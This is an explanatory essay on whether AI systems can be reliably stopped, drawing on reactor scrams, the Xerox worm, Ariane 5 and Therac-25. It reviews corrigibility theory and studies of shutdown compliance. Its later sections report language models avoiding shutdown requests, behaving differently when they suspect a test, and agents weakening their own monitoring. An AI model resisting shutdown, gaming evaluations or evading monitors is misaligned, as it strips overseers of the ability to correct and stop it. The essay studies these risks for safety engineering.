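Red Hat's rule about separate networks addresses this weakness. GitHub already knew that its file servers depended on the ordinary network to communicate. This made the network a common cause, and one fault both raised the false alarm and blocked some of the commands. A group of three or more servers can also protect itself by letting only a majority give fencing orders. A pair that has lost contact has no majority, so Red Hat suggests giving one server a longer delay, which lets the other act first and survive.

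After the outage, GitHub decided to suspend automatic takeovers before any network change, however small. SNAP-10A's operators had made a similar choice when they left the automatic shutdown unarmed. GitHub's engineers could turn automatic takeovers back on afterwards, but if a file server failed during the work, somebody would have to replace it by hand.

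## Where does software break the analogy?

Air brakes, emergency stops and fencing switches all act on a particular physical machine. A program is less tied to its machine than a chain reaction is to its core. It can run in several places at once, and after it stops in one place, a copy can start in another. Copies also contain the same errors, and work left unfinished when a program stops can cause problems later. Ordinary handwritten software has all of these problems too, though some matter much more than others.

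### The worm at Xerox

Around 1980, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, had more than 100 computers on one network, and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms, which were programs that each ran on several of these idle machines at once. Each running copy was called a segment, and the segments regularly sent each other status messages. If a segment went silent, as it would when someone switched off its machine, the others found another idle machine and loaded the program onto it.

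One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When anyone restarted one, the worm loaded itself onto the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted and no longer started properly, so the worm never had enough working copies and kept trying to load more. They couldn't tell which machines still held working copies, and some of the computers were in locked rooms.

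They ended it with a special network message, prepared in case a worm got out of control, that commanded every segment to stop regardless of what else it was doing. All the segments stopped, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building. But this stop depended on the program's own code. It worked because the fault had left intact the part of each segment that responded to the message.

Disconnecting the network could have made things worse. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If somebody broke the connection between them, each segment would treat the other as dead and replace it, so one worm would become two.

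SNAP-10A could not do this. A second reactor would have needed its own uranium, beryllium and rocket, whereas copying a program takes few resources. Copying also makes it harder to stop a program reliably. SNAP-10A had two devices that could release its reflector, and in some emergencies either would have been enough. A program that runs at many sites is fully stopped only if the stop works at every site. The table is based on the assumptions that each site's stop works 99.8 percent of the time, the figure Atomics International estimated for its heated link, and that the stops fail independently.

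| Sites that must all stop | Chance that at least one keeps running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

One surviving site matters only if the program can do its work there. The worm could run on any idle computer in the building, but many AI systems need much more. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on a large fleet of specialised chips in several data centres. Nobody could have resumed that training on a few office computers. A finished model is much easier to restart elsewhere, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

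### Services built to lose parts

Large training runs used to be easy to interrupt by accident because thousands of chips worked in step, so one broken chip could hold up all the others. Engineers have spent several years removing that weakness, which has also made it harder to stop a run by removing one part.

For the first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the model's state in the chips' memory so that training could resume from an intact copy after a failure. This and other changes raised the share of time the largest job spent on useful work from 85 to 97 percent. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour. The run lost only tens of seconds to each failure, when previously it might have waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines. It then continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed while the failed group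 of chips recovered.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, goes further by dividing the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. A central program, the synchroniser, collects updates from the groups and merges them. It needs updates from only a minimum number of groups, so it can leave out any that are broken or slow.

The Google team tested the design by simulating failures on far more chips than the thousands it actually used. It assumed that each chip would fail about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. The simulation gave these results:

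| Groups of chips | Time with some training under way | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 54% |
| 4 | 99% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

The second column matters most to someone who wants to stop the run. With 16 groups, losing one leaves the other 15 training. The synchroniser is the nearest thing to a reflector in this design, because without it nobody can combine the groups' work. But the groups don't wait for it between steps, so if it disappeared, they would probably carry on for a while as 16 separate copies that drifted apart.

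These designs keep a run going when chips break, but they don't prevent its owner from stopping it. Google can still end the job with an ordinary command or by switching off all the chips, which it owns and can find. A physical stop takes more time and work when a run is spread across many groups, but it is impossible only if some of the hardware is beyond the reach of whoever wants to stop the run.

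### Cutting the power at a known site

Software always runs on hardware that needs electricity, so someone who knows where a program is running and can disconnect the mains, the batteries and the generators can stop it whatever the program does. This is the best reply to the argument that software can't have a reflector.

On 1 March 2026, drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the company's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off power to one burning site and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. The firefighters did not need access to the software inside to cut the power.

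The power cut stopped the computers in one building, but any service with a copy elsewhere could start again. AWS advised its customers to restart their services from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

Cloud companies sell this ability to move. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that each AWS region contains several availability zones, which are physically separate data centres that back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, which was more than many customers' recovery plans allowed for.

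Some customers lost data permanently. In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS said it couldn't restore data held only in one of the damaged UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It also couldn't restore data held only in the Bahrain region, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Damage there had spread across several zones and was more than even services using multiple zones could withstand.

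Whether a service survived therefore depended largely on where its copies were. To stop a program permanently by physical means, people need a complete list of the sites that run it, the power supplies at each site and the saved copies that could restart it. A company with good records could draw up that list for a training run in its own data centres, but nobody could do so for a model that anyone can download.

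Cutting the power is also easier to undo than ejecting a reflector, because a data centre restarts when somebody restores the supply. This is useful after a false alarm, but it means that a lasting stop depends on who controls the supply afterwards.

### Copies that fail together

Installing the same program on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. Such a mistake caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two navigation units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby unit stopped. The active unit stopped in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, for the same reason.

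The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to software that tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The code was written for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the value was too big. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but each inertial reference unit responded to the error by shutting down. The main computer then read an error message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

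In the common-cause calculations used for reactors, a fault like this has a beta factor of 100 percent. Any number of identical units would have stopped just as promptly, so adding more of them provides no benefit.

An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If the programmers' mistakes are independent, two of three versions will rarely be wrong at the same time. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the mistakes are independent.

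Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. They wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million new tests. They compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

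The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of tests with joint failures would have been about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was about ten times the expected number and about 100 standard deviations above it.

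Many of the shared failures came from the same misunderstandings. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, some students tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities, so classmates copying each other can't explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults either.

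Separate versions were still worth having, because voting among three would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, whereas a single program failed on about 700 on average. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed on about one test in a million, so the usual theory would have understated the trio's failure rate more than thirtyfold. The figure of 37 is slightly pessimistic, because two programs that fail on the same test may get different parts of the answer wrong.

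Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by students with little work experience. However, the programmer with the most experience in real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing each version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made this much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But these versions aren't necessarily independent. Those written by the same model might share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

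Identical copies can also make a system easier to stop, as with the Xerox worm, because the same stop can be built into every copy. However, a fault that disables the stop in one copy will disable it in all of them.

### Software in place of an interlock

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that relied on software for much of its safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. The most revealing comparison in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is with an earlier machine, the Therac-20.

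The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which blocked the beam when the machine wasn't set up safely. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited designed the Therac-25, it left out some of these devices and relied on software instead. After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had noticed them because the interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, but comparing them is about as close as accident history comes to a controlled test of a hardware interlock.

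When the company analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion but gave no reason for the figure. During an overdose, the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors, which gave a low reading.

The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 safe. The repairs included a hardware circuit that detected a dangerous pulse of radiation and shut off the beam before the next one. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that designers still often replaced hardware backups with software, and often used software to control the backups they kept.

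The second habit is a particular risk for anyone who plans to stop an AI system by cutting its power. A power switch controlled over a network depends on the software that relays the command. It may be far more independent of the AI system than a shutdown command sent to the system itself, but it is less independent than a breaker that a person opens by hand.

Nuclear regulators have faced the same question as plants replaced older protection circuits with digital ones. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review such systems, acknowledges that nobody can fully test most digital systems or know every way they might fail. Redundant equipment may be vulnerable to a common-cause failure if it uses identical copies of software or was built to identical requirements. Identical requirements matter because separate programmers can make the same mistakes when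 they work from the same flawed specification. Hidden connections and shared resources are also warning signs.

The NRC considers these failures impossible to predict with traditional design methods, so its reviewers concentrate on their effects. An applicant must assume that a shared fault disables the digital system, then show that the plant can cope or that the risk is small. If the risk is significant and nothing else adequately addresses it, the plant must have a diverse means of protection, one unlikely to suffer from the same fault. The backup can be automatic or manual, and it can do a different job from the system it backs up, as long as it protects the plant.

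The guidance also calls for displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves, including control of the chain reaction. Applicants may propose another arrangement if it is equally safe. A 2023 policy change allowed them to rely more on risk arguments, so the rules don't require a separate automatic backup in every case.

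The reviewers also have to consider spurious shutdowns. When machines run identical software, a shared fault could shut down many healthy ones at once just as easily as it could leave a dangerous one running.

### When off is not a safe state

A number that was too big triggered the Ariane rocket's failure, but the inquiry board wrote that the decision to stop the processors "finally proved fatal". Both navigation units were healthy, but their specification required them to shut down after any software error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit could take over. However, a unit that shut down in flight couldn't restart, because it couldn't recalculate which way the rocket was pointing.

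The Ariane 501 inquiry board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data, according to the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*. ESA accepted this recommendation. Its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists, among other corrections, that the processor should no longer shut down when it detects a fault.

Railway signals are an easier case. Knight and Leveson mention a system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden in which two programs controlled the signals. If their outputs differed, the signals turned red. Trains can wait at a red signal, so stopping was safe even when the system couldn't determine which program was wrong.

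A scrammed reactor keeps producing decay heat, but engineers can calculate how much and provide cooling in advance. The effects a program leaves behind when it stops are much less predictable. Suppose a program is moving $100 between two bank accounts, and the power fails after it has taken the money out of the first but before it has added it to the second. A well-designed database logs each step and uses the log to cancel the unfinished transfer when it restarts. But it can't use the log to take back a payment that has already gone to another bank, or an email that somebody has read.

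Scheduled jobs are harder to deal with than decay heat. If a program has asked another computer to run a task at the end of the month, the task will run on time even if the first computer has been off for weeks. Unlike the heat, which fades, a scheduled job may do nothing for a month and then have its full effect. Whoever stops the program therefore has to find out what it set up on other machines, which is far easier if those machines keep good records.

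The most serious concern in stopping a program can be the people and equipment that rely on it, as the power cut at New York's subway control centre showed. A hospital that depends on a computer for drug doses or ventilator settings needs a backup that works independently before anyone can safely switch the computer off.

A timed stop like the one in factories would give a program a fixed period to finish transactions, cancel scheduled jobs and hand over to a backup before the power goes off. But the program keeps running during that period, which may be unacceptable if the program itself is the danger, especially if it can anticipate being stopped.

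## What changes when the system to be stopped has learned its behaviour?

SNAP-10A's core responded to neutrons and heat, so a plan to eject its reflector could not affect its behaviour. If a trained AI system's instructions or the files it works with contain signs of a coming shutdown, the system may behave differently in response, possibly before anyone orders the stop.

This problem arises when a system has information about its own shutdown, can affect whether it happens and pursues a goal that shutdown would interrupt. Learning alone doesn't cause it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play games. MuZero has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to affect them, so whether it stops depends only on what they do. Companies are now building AI agents, which carry out long tasks using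 software tools, and an agent with broad knowledge and many tools may meet all three conditions.

Words like "goal" and "preference" describe only behaviour here. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first when both are available.

### The shutdown problem

An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so it can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a drive to survive. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

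Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a design problem. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button that chooses whatever action has the highest expected score, and they looked for a scoring rule that would make the agent do five things:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it or cause anyone else to press it
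- build other programs only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Designers can award an agent points for shutting down, but the right number is hard to set. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, or give up one of its 10 points to change the chance of a press to either 10 or 90 percent. The table shows its expected score.

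| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by leaving the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. Below that range it does best by preventing the button from being pressed, and above it by causing a press. If interfering lost the agent a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, the range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

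Soares and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded too highly for being shut down might do harm on purpose so that people would switch it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless proposes building systems whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that this objection can be overcome.

Even a well-chosen shutdown score would soon be wrong, because the score the agent expects from continuing to run changes as it works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method that keeps adjusting the shutdown score to match. They proved that an agent scored this way would give up nothing to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, but the method has two faults.

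The agent would also make no effort to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it writes software to control machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a stop command took any extra effort, the agent would leave the command out, because the adjustment would make up for any points it lost at shutdown.

The other fault is that the agent judges each action only by what happens if nobody presses the button. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent arranges for tails to trigger the button, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives this arrangement 10 points. The agent therefore has a reason to cause its own shutdown half the time, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

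Soares and colleagues also reject simply adding penalties for interference. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. The agent would still have a reason to interfere, and the penalties would cover only the kinds of interference their designers had thought to define. SNAP-10A's engineers could compare the force of their springs with the strongest weld they thought possible, because a weld doesn't change in response to the spring. An agent pursuing a goal may respond to each new obstacle.

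The work assumes that somebody can define "shut down". An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it suddenly let go of the heavy machinery, but taking everything apart safely could keep it running for days. Soares and colleagues left both the definition and the main problem open.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence of what that person wants.

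The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain whether a particular action would. It can take the action without giving the person a chance to intervene, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action if it were good and block it if it were bad, so waiting for that person's decision would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

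Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2, the value of acting at once, only when the person's error rate e is below 0.4. If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, so the robot gains by deferring. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by acting at once.

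The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. With equal stakes, a robot that expects an action to be good gains by deferring only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. As the robot becomes more confident, that standard becomes very hard for the person to meet.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
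|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A robot can be right to ignore a person with poor judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But ignoring people is dangerous if the robot's confidence in its own judgement is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey. In one example, an error might make the robot 99.9 percent confident that its action is good when the true figure is 60 percent. It would then overrule a person who is wrong only once in a hundred decisions, even though its action would be worth 2 on average and deferring would be worth 5.9.

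The original game used a simple model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

The problem is harder when the person can't see everything the AI system sees. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2024) found that a system with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the system and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the system defer less.

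Designers could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what it needed another way, it might gain by avoiding shutdown until then.

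The game also assumes that designers can give the robot the aim of benefiting the person, but nobody can yet guarantee that training will do this.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's 2024 paper proves three theorems that apply to more kinds of agent than the results of Soares and colleagues. Roughly, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence the button later, which is a problem because long tasks require patience.

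Each theorem depends on certain conditions, so an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes violating the condition that preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one of them settles the choice, but an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after the improvement. Thornley's example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still picks at random after chocolate chips are added to the mint, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

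Thornley's proposed agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. Among five-hour runs, it might always choose the one that earns its user the most money. Between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run, it would choose at random, no matter how much more one earned. Thornley would train this behaviour by reducing the agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length.

Thornley proposes a third line of defence, which is to train agents to lack a preference about how long they run before shutdown. The first two are training agents always to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. Both could fail because developers reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent learns something unintended from correct rewards, or because it starts working against its training. Developers also have no reliable way to check what an agent has learned. A lack of preference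 about running time is much simpler to teach, and it would keep even an agent with bad goals from resisting shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this makes agents less useful. He reviews experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins in a grid and to choose evenly between short and long games. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one a hundred. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game, while one of Thornley's agents would choose it half the time and average about 50 coins. The loss grows with the value of the longer game.

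Thornley expects such stark choices to be uncommon in real use. If every action leaves some chance of each possible running time, the agent can compare all the actions, and it does so as though it could not affect when it will be shut down. It would still pass up benefits that come only from running longer. It would also do nothing to avoid accidental shutdowns if doing so required any sacrifice, so its owner would have to guard against them some other way.

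### Does theory predict resistance?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be difficult in the cases that matter most, where an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe. An agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong.

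The off-switch example shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose the robot is 60 percent confident that its action is good, and a person who is wrong one time in ten tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 14 percent. Continuing is then worth about −7, so the robot should comply. If it had started at 99 percent, the same request would lower its confidence only to about 92 percent. Continuing would still be worth about +8, so the robot should continue. Thorstad's argument therefore works well for an agent that has good aims and takes people's warnings seriously, but less well for an overconfident one.

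In other theorems, most of the goals an agent might have favour avoiding shutdown. One of these, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that modern systems apply what they have learned to similar cases, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related theorem by Turner and colleagues on similar grounds. How an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has.

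These are good objections to the claim that almost any capable agent will resist shutdown. But they don't show that a particular agent will comply, which the designer of a shutdown path would need to know.

### How often do models stop when asked?

In the best-known measurements, Schlatter and colleagues tested models released in 2025. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

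Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent. Telling it that the instruction took priority over everything else lowered the rate to 2 percent.

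Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, questioned whether this was resistance. They found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. On this reading, the models had two conflicting instructions and followed the one about finishing the task. Thorstad adds that the study used a single harmless task and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern.

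The DeepMind explanation is plausible and makes the result less sinister. But it is less reassuring about shutdown, because someone ordering an emergency stop can't be sure that earlier instructions anticipated the conflict. By contrast, cutting the current to a reactor's control rods has the same effect however its operating manual is worded.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more varied situations. They inserted a shutdown request into records of AI agents doing programming work and recorded what a model did next. The records came from two standard tests of programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real software developers. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

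Each model could verify by digital signature that the request came from its trusted operator. Even so, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. In most failures on the two standard tests, the model kept working rather than openly refusing, so a check for refusals alone would have missed them.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two standard tests without the signature system, using fewer trials. Separately, they placed unauthorised shutdown requests in data that the agents read while working. Agents should ignore such requests, so stopping was an error in this test. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

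| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

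Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed real shutdown requests also tended to obey false ones. Reactor engineers face the same trade-off between a scram that fails and a spurious trip. A signature is a better check than SNAP-10A's paired commands, which shared a decoder, although here the model itself decided whether to use the signature.

The models' stated reasons for continuing varied. On Terminal-Bench, 39 percent of the failures included a statement that the request looked suspicious, mostly from Qwen, which seldom checked the signature. In other cases, the stated reason was that the task took priority or was nearly finished. One model treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. On SWE-bench, about half of the failures included no reason. Another AI model classified these statements, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not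 be the real cause.

Some of the failures may be mistakes in using the system. In 18.5 percent of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work, but selected the option to postpone. Others are harder to excuse because the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine, as it had in about 61 percent of the SWE-chat failures.

GPT-5.6-Sol's highest failure rate with signatures, 0.3 percent, is close to the 0.2 percent that Atomics International estimated for SNAP-10A's heated link. But the rates for some models changed greatly with the wording and setting. Kimi failed in 0.3 percent of SWE-bench trials, but in 7.4 percent of the SWE-chat trials that cited an emergency elsewhere. Qwen failed in 18.2 percent of the SWE-chat trials that plainly told it to stop. Engineers could list and test the main conditions that make a heated link fail more often, such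 as voltage and temperature, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

Four models had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 trials each, but those trials came from only 50 sessions. Up to about 6 percent of similar sessions could therefore still contain a failure.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would try to prevent a request to stop, which is the behaviour that most concerned Soares and colleagues. It measures only what the model does after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. The goals all came from the assigned tasks, so the results provide little evidence about a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training. A reply agreeing to stop also doesn't prove that the program has ended, let alone that any copies of it have.

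### When a model suspects a test

When engineers at EBR-II switched off the coolant pumps, the reactor's response could not depend on whether it was being tested. But a model might comply because it has detected signs of an evaluation, then behave differently in ordinary use.

Biyani and colleagues used real developer sessions partly to make their tests harder to recognise. They had two other AI models judge how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made the records look much more like tests. Records of real use averaged 0.81, which means the judges found the SWE-chat tests about as natural as ordinary work even after the request. This is encouraging, but the judges were not the models under test, which might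 detect different cues.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it doesn't, but the suspicion makes a good result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model passes 1,000 shutdown tests and mentions in 900 of them that it may be in a test. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't mention this. A hundred successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, whereas a thousand would have limited it to about 0.3 percent. Even those 100 are uncertain evidence, because the model may have suspected a test without saying so in words that researchers can read.

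Running more tests of the same kind won't solve this. Testers need evidence from real use, or from situations the model can't distinguish from it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, considers how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in operation and investigate after an incident. If all three became harder together, developers could not easily use one to make up for another.

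Successful tests lose value, but a failed test is still informative because it shows that the model sometimes won't stop. Cutting the power avoids part of the problem, because engineers can test the switch without involving the model. Those tests still don't show what the model might do before somebody uses the switch.

### Learned parts in the shutdown path

So far, the learned system has been the one to be stopped, but a learned component can also be part of another system's shutdown path. Even if the final step is a simple power switch, something has to detect that a stop is needed.

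SNAP-10A's automatic circuit only had to detect a low voltage. No single measurement shows that an AI agent's work has become dangerous, and a large company's agents may take more actions than its staff can review. Developers therefore use AI models as monitors. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article from AI News, describes one that checks the coding agents OpenAI's employees use.

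The monitor may not be independent of the agent. If both come from the same company, they may share training data, methods or even an underlying model, and so may share blind spots. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students who wrote separate programs made some of the same mistakes without any such connection. An agent may also be able to affect its monitor, which a reactor core can't do to a voltage sensor. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

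The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have considered what it would take to trust learned components in safety systems. Their paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), is neither a requirement nor official guidance, but it applies familiar engineering principles to AI in some detail.

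Its most important finding for a shutdown path is that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Atomics International could estimate a reliability of 0.998 for its heated link from a few tests and the strength of the metal. Without an accepted way to produce such a figure for a learned monitor, engineers have no reliable input for the usual formulas for combining safeguards. Testing alone can't provide one, because most AI systems are so complex that tests cover only a tiny share of their possible states. If a component keeps learning or its developers retrain it, earlier test results may no longer apply.

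The three regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. People have time to check an AI's output before using it when the AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, but they may not when it runs a protection function. A monitor that has to stop a fast-moving agent would belong with the protection functions, where either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must cope when it fails.

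The regulators mainly advise getting reliability from the rest of the design. Engineers should use the simplest technology that will do the job, and add independent layers so that safety never depends on a single part. They can also use conventional equipment to limit what the AI component can do. If every output it is allowed to produce is safe, an unexpected failure matters much less.

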